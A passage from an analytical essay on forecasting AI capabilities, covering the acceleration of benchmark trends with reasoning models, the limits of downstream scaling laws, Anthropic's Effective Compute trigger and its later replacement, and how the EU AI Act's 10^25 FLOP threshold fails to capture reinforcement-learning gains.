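On the slower trend, a score of 162 would have arrived in late 2029, more than three years after it actually did. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so measurement error can't explain the miss. A forecaster with only pre-o1 data would have missed by more, because the 6-point rate includes non-reasoning models released after o1. The best score rose by less than 4 points in the 15 months between GPT-4, in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

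Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, judging each by how well it predicted later models. On three measures, a separate straight line for reasoning models did best, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper. The fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no break. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

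The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, puts the break in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The rate rises from about 8 points a year to about 15, though the early data are very uncertain. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in that measure to October 2024. In a comment on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one reader suggests a break as late as mid-2024 and asks whether cleaner training data could have contributed.

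Testing models without written reasoning gives better evidence on the cause. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had models answer questions from 43 benchmarks without writing out steps. The best models could do tasks that take a person about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. With written reasoning allowed, the doubling time for recent models is about 3.5 months, down from seven, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. Progress without written reasoning seems to have continued at its usual pace while the new paradigm added a second, faster kind of progress.

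A forecaster who noticed the break early could have switched to the steeper line and forecast well. But they would have needed results from several models of the new kind to fit that line, so they could only have switched after the first surprise.

### What developers disclose

Developers know far more than outsiders, but their statements often leave out the numbers a forecast needs. For example, OpenAI's plots for o1 don't give units for compute.

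Safety documents have similar limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, commits the company to publishing reports on its models' risks but lets it remove technical details of the models and training methods. Outside reviewers may see nearly everything but can't publish a model's architecture, cost or size. Readers can therefore learn the reviewers' conclusions about a model's risks without getting the data for a scaling law.

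### From loss to dangerous abilities

A good scaling law for loss is only the first step in forecasting a dangerous ability. The next step, predicting scores on particular tasks, often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

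Some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. On some other tasks, performance falls with size, or falls and then rises. Choosing the metric carefully removes some of this irregularity but not all of it.

A small error in the forecast loss can also become a large error in predicted task performance. Suppose a model's pass rate on a task rises from 10% to 90% along an S-shaped curve as its loss falls from 2.2 to 2.0. Near the middle of that curve, a 1% error in the forecast loss shifts the predicted pass rate by about 11 percentage points.

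In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have similar capabilities, even with different architectures or training settings, provided the pretraining data are the same. If that holds for the next architecture, a forecaster could keep the old relation between loss and capabilities and refit only the relation between compute and loss. It might not, since sparse mixture-of-experts models did worse on reading comprehension than other models with equal loss. The result also offers little help with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's capabilities after pretraining.

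The scaling laws for reasoning models predict pass rates directly instead of loss, but for problems much like those in training. These pass rates don't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which depends on many skills at once, the help the person already has, and how many attempts they can make.

### Anthropic's effective compute

Some safety rules use compute to decide when a model needs closer testing. Anthropic's used a measure called Effective Compute, and how it worked shows why the lack of a scaling law can matter in practice.

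Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if either of these was true:

- Its performance on automated tests in risky areas had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in Effective Compute would produce.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since the last assessment.

Effective Compute expresses a performance gain as the extra training compute that would have produced it, so calculating it requires a scaling trend. For example, if loss falls as C^(−0.05), using four times as much compute lowers loss by about 7%. A new model whose loss is 7% lower therefore counts as a fourfold increase in effective compute, even if it used no more actual compute.

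The definition refers to improvements in a pretrained model, and Anthropic planned to track the measure during pretraining. Reinforcement learning for reasoning comes after pretraining, so it fits more naturally under the second condition. In effect, the policy used a scaling law for pretraining but calendar time for reinforcement learning, because Anthropic had no metric for the improvements covered by the second condition.

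A fixed schedule guarantees regular tests, but the amount of progress between them can vary. At Epoch AI's rates, the best index score rises by 3 points in six months for non-reasoning models and by 7 for reasoning models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could order an earlier assessment, which gave some protection against a sudden jump.

Anthropic had already found compute-based margins hard to use. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between tests and dangerous capability levels. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that its evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It dropped the fixed number and judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions might become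 necessary later.

The complete rewrite of February 2026 went further, and in version 3.4 the term "Effective Compute" appears only in the change history. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. If it judges that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

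The new trigger can cover any paradigm because it doesn't depend on how a model got better. It is also harder for an outsider to check, since "significantly" isn't defined by a number. Anthropic doesn't say that reasoning models led to the change. Its main stated reason for the whole rewrite is that one company can't keep the overall risk low by itself.

### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act still uses raw compute to identify models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total matches the most advanced models and so poses this risk, which brings extra obligations. The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk, and a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations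 for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

Reinforcement learning presumably counts toward the total, since a passage of the Act quoted by Open Future (2025), a European think tank, lists it among the usual training methods. But including it may make little difference. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding 20% for reinforcement learning, the higher of the two estimates for DeepSeek's reasoning models, brings R1 to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under half the threshold.

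Yet that stage of training raised the score on Epoch AI's index from 133 for the original DeepSeek-V3 to 140 for R1, a gain equal to more than a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Llama 3.1 405B, at nearly four times the threshold, scores 129. The presumption therefore covers Llama, the weakest of these three models, while R1, the strongest, is covered only if the Commission designates it.

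Larger companies' reasoning models probably do exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but because of the models they started from. Epoch AI lists o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as likely to be above that threshold, mainly because each builds on a frontier model. It couldn't estimate their compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average even for ordinary language models.

Under a separate rule in the Commission's guidelines, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model. The guide figure for a significant change is more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used under 1% of the pretraining compute, so that stage alone is far below that threshold. Out-Law News reported that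 during the 2025 consultation, the EU's AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk rules.

In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* argued that efficiency gains, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and reinforcement learning were undermining the Act's compute threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the relation between compute and ability differs between paradigms. A threshold that adjusted for the difference would need a scaling law for each paradigm.

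### How much a missing law matters

The lack of a scaling law matters most when safety measures take a long time to prepare. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability only once a model has it, and by then the developer may already be using the model internally, or someone may have stolen it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put safeguards in place before the next capability level. A company with such a commitment needs to know roughly how far away the next level is.

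How long the sixfold buffer lasts can depend heavily on the paradigm. If compute grows fourfold a year, as it did for frontier models from 2018 to 2024, the buffer lasts about 15 months. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, roughly the pace from o1 to o3, a sixfold buffer in that compute lasts about three months. The two buffers needn't represent the same gain in ability, and nobody can convert one into the other without a law for the new paradigm. Relevant abilities may also change suddenly with scale, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis.

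However, published scaling laws would have given only limited warning, because they mostly predict loss or mathematics scores, which don't reliably predict dangerous abilities. A direct test measures the finished model regardless of how the developer trained it, so it would have detected R1's improvement, which a compute threshold missed. Regulators can also require such tests. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

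Direct testing also has problems. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Tests can also miss abilities that a better method would bring out. Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations hadn't used basic techniques such as letting the model write out its reasoning or make several attempts. In February 2026, it said that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

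Direct testing is a better basis than a scaling law for deciding whether to release a particular model, because even an accurate law leaves too much uncertainty about specific abilities. But it is a poor substitute for a law when deciding months ahead how much security to build or whether to start a much larger run. Developers could partly make up for the lack of a law by running the same dangerous-capability tests on at least four versions of a model trained with different amounts of compute, and publishing the results with units. Outsiders could then plot the trend for the ability they care about, possibly long before anyone fits a law for the paradigm.
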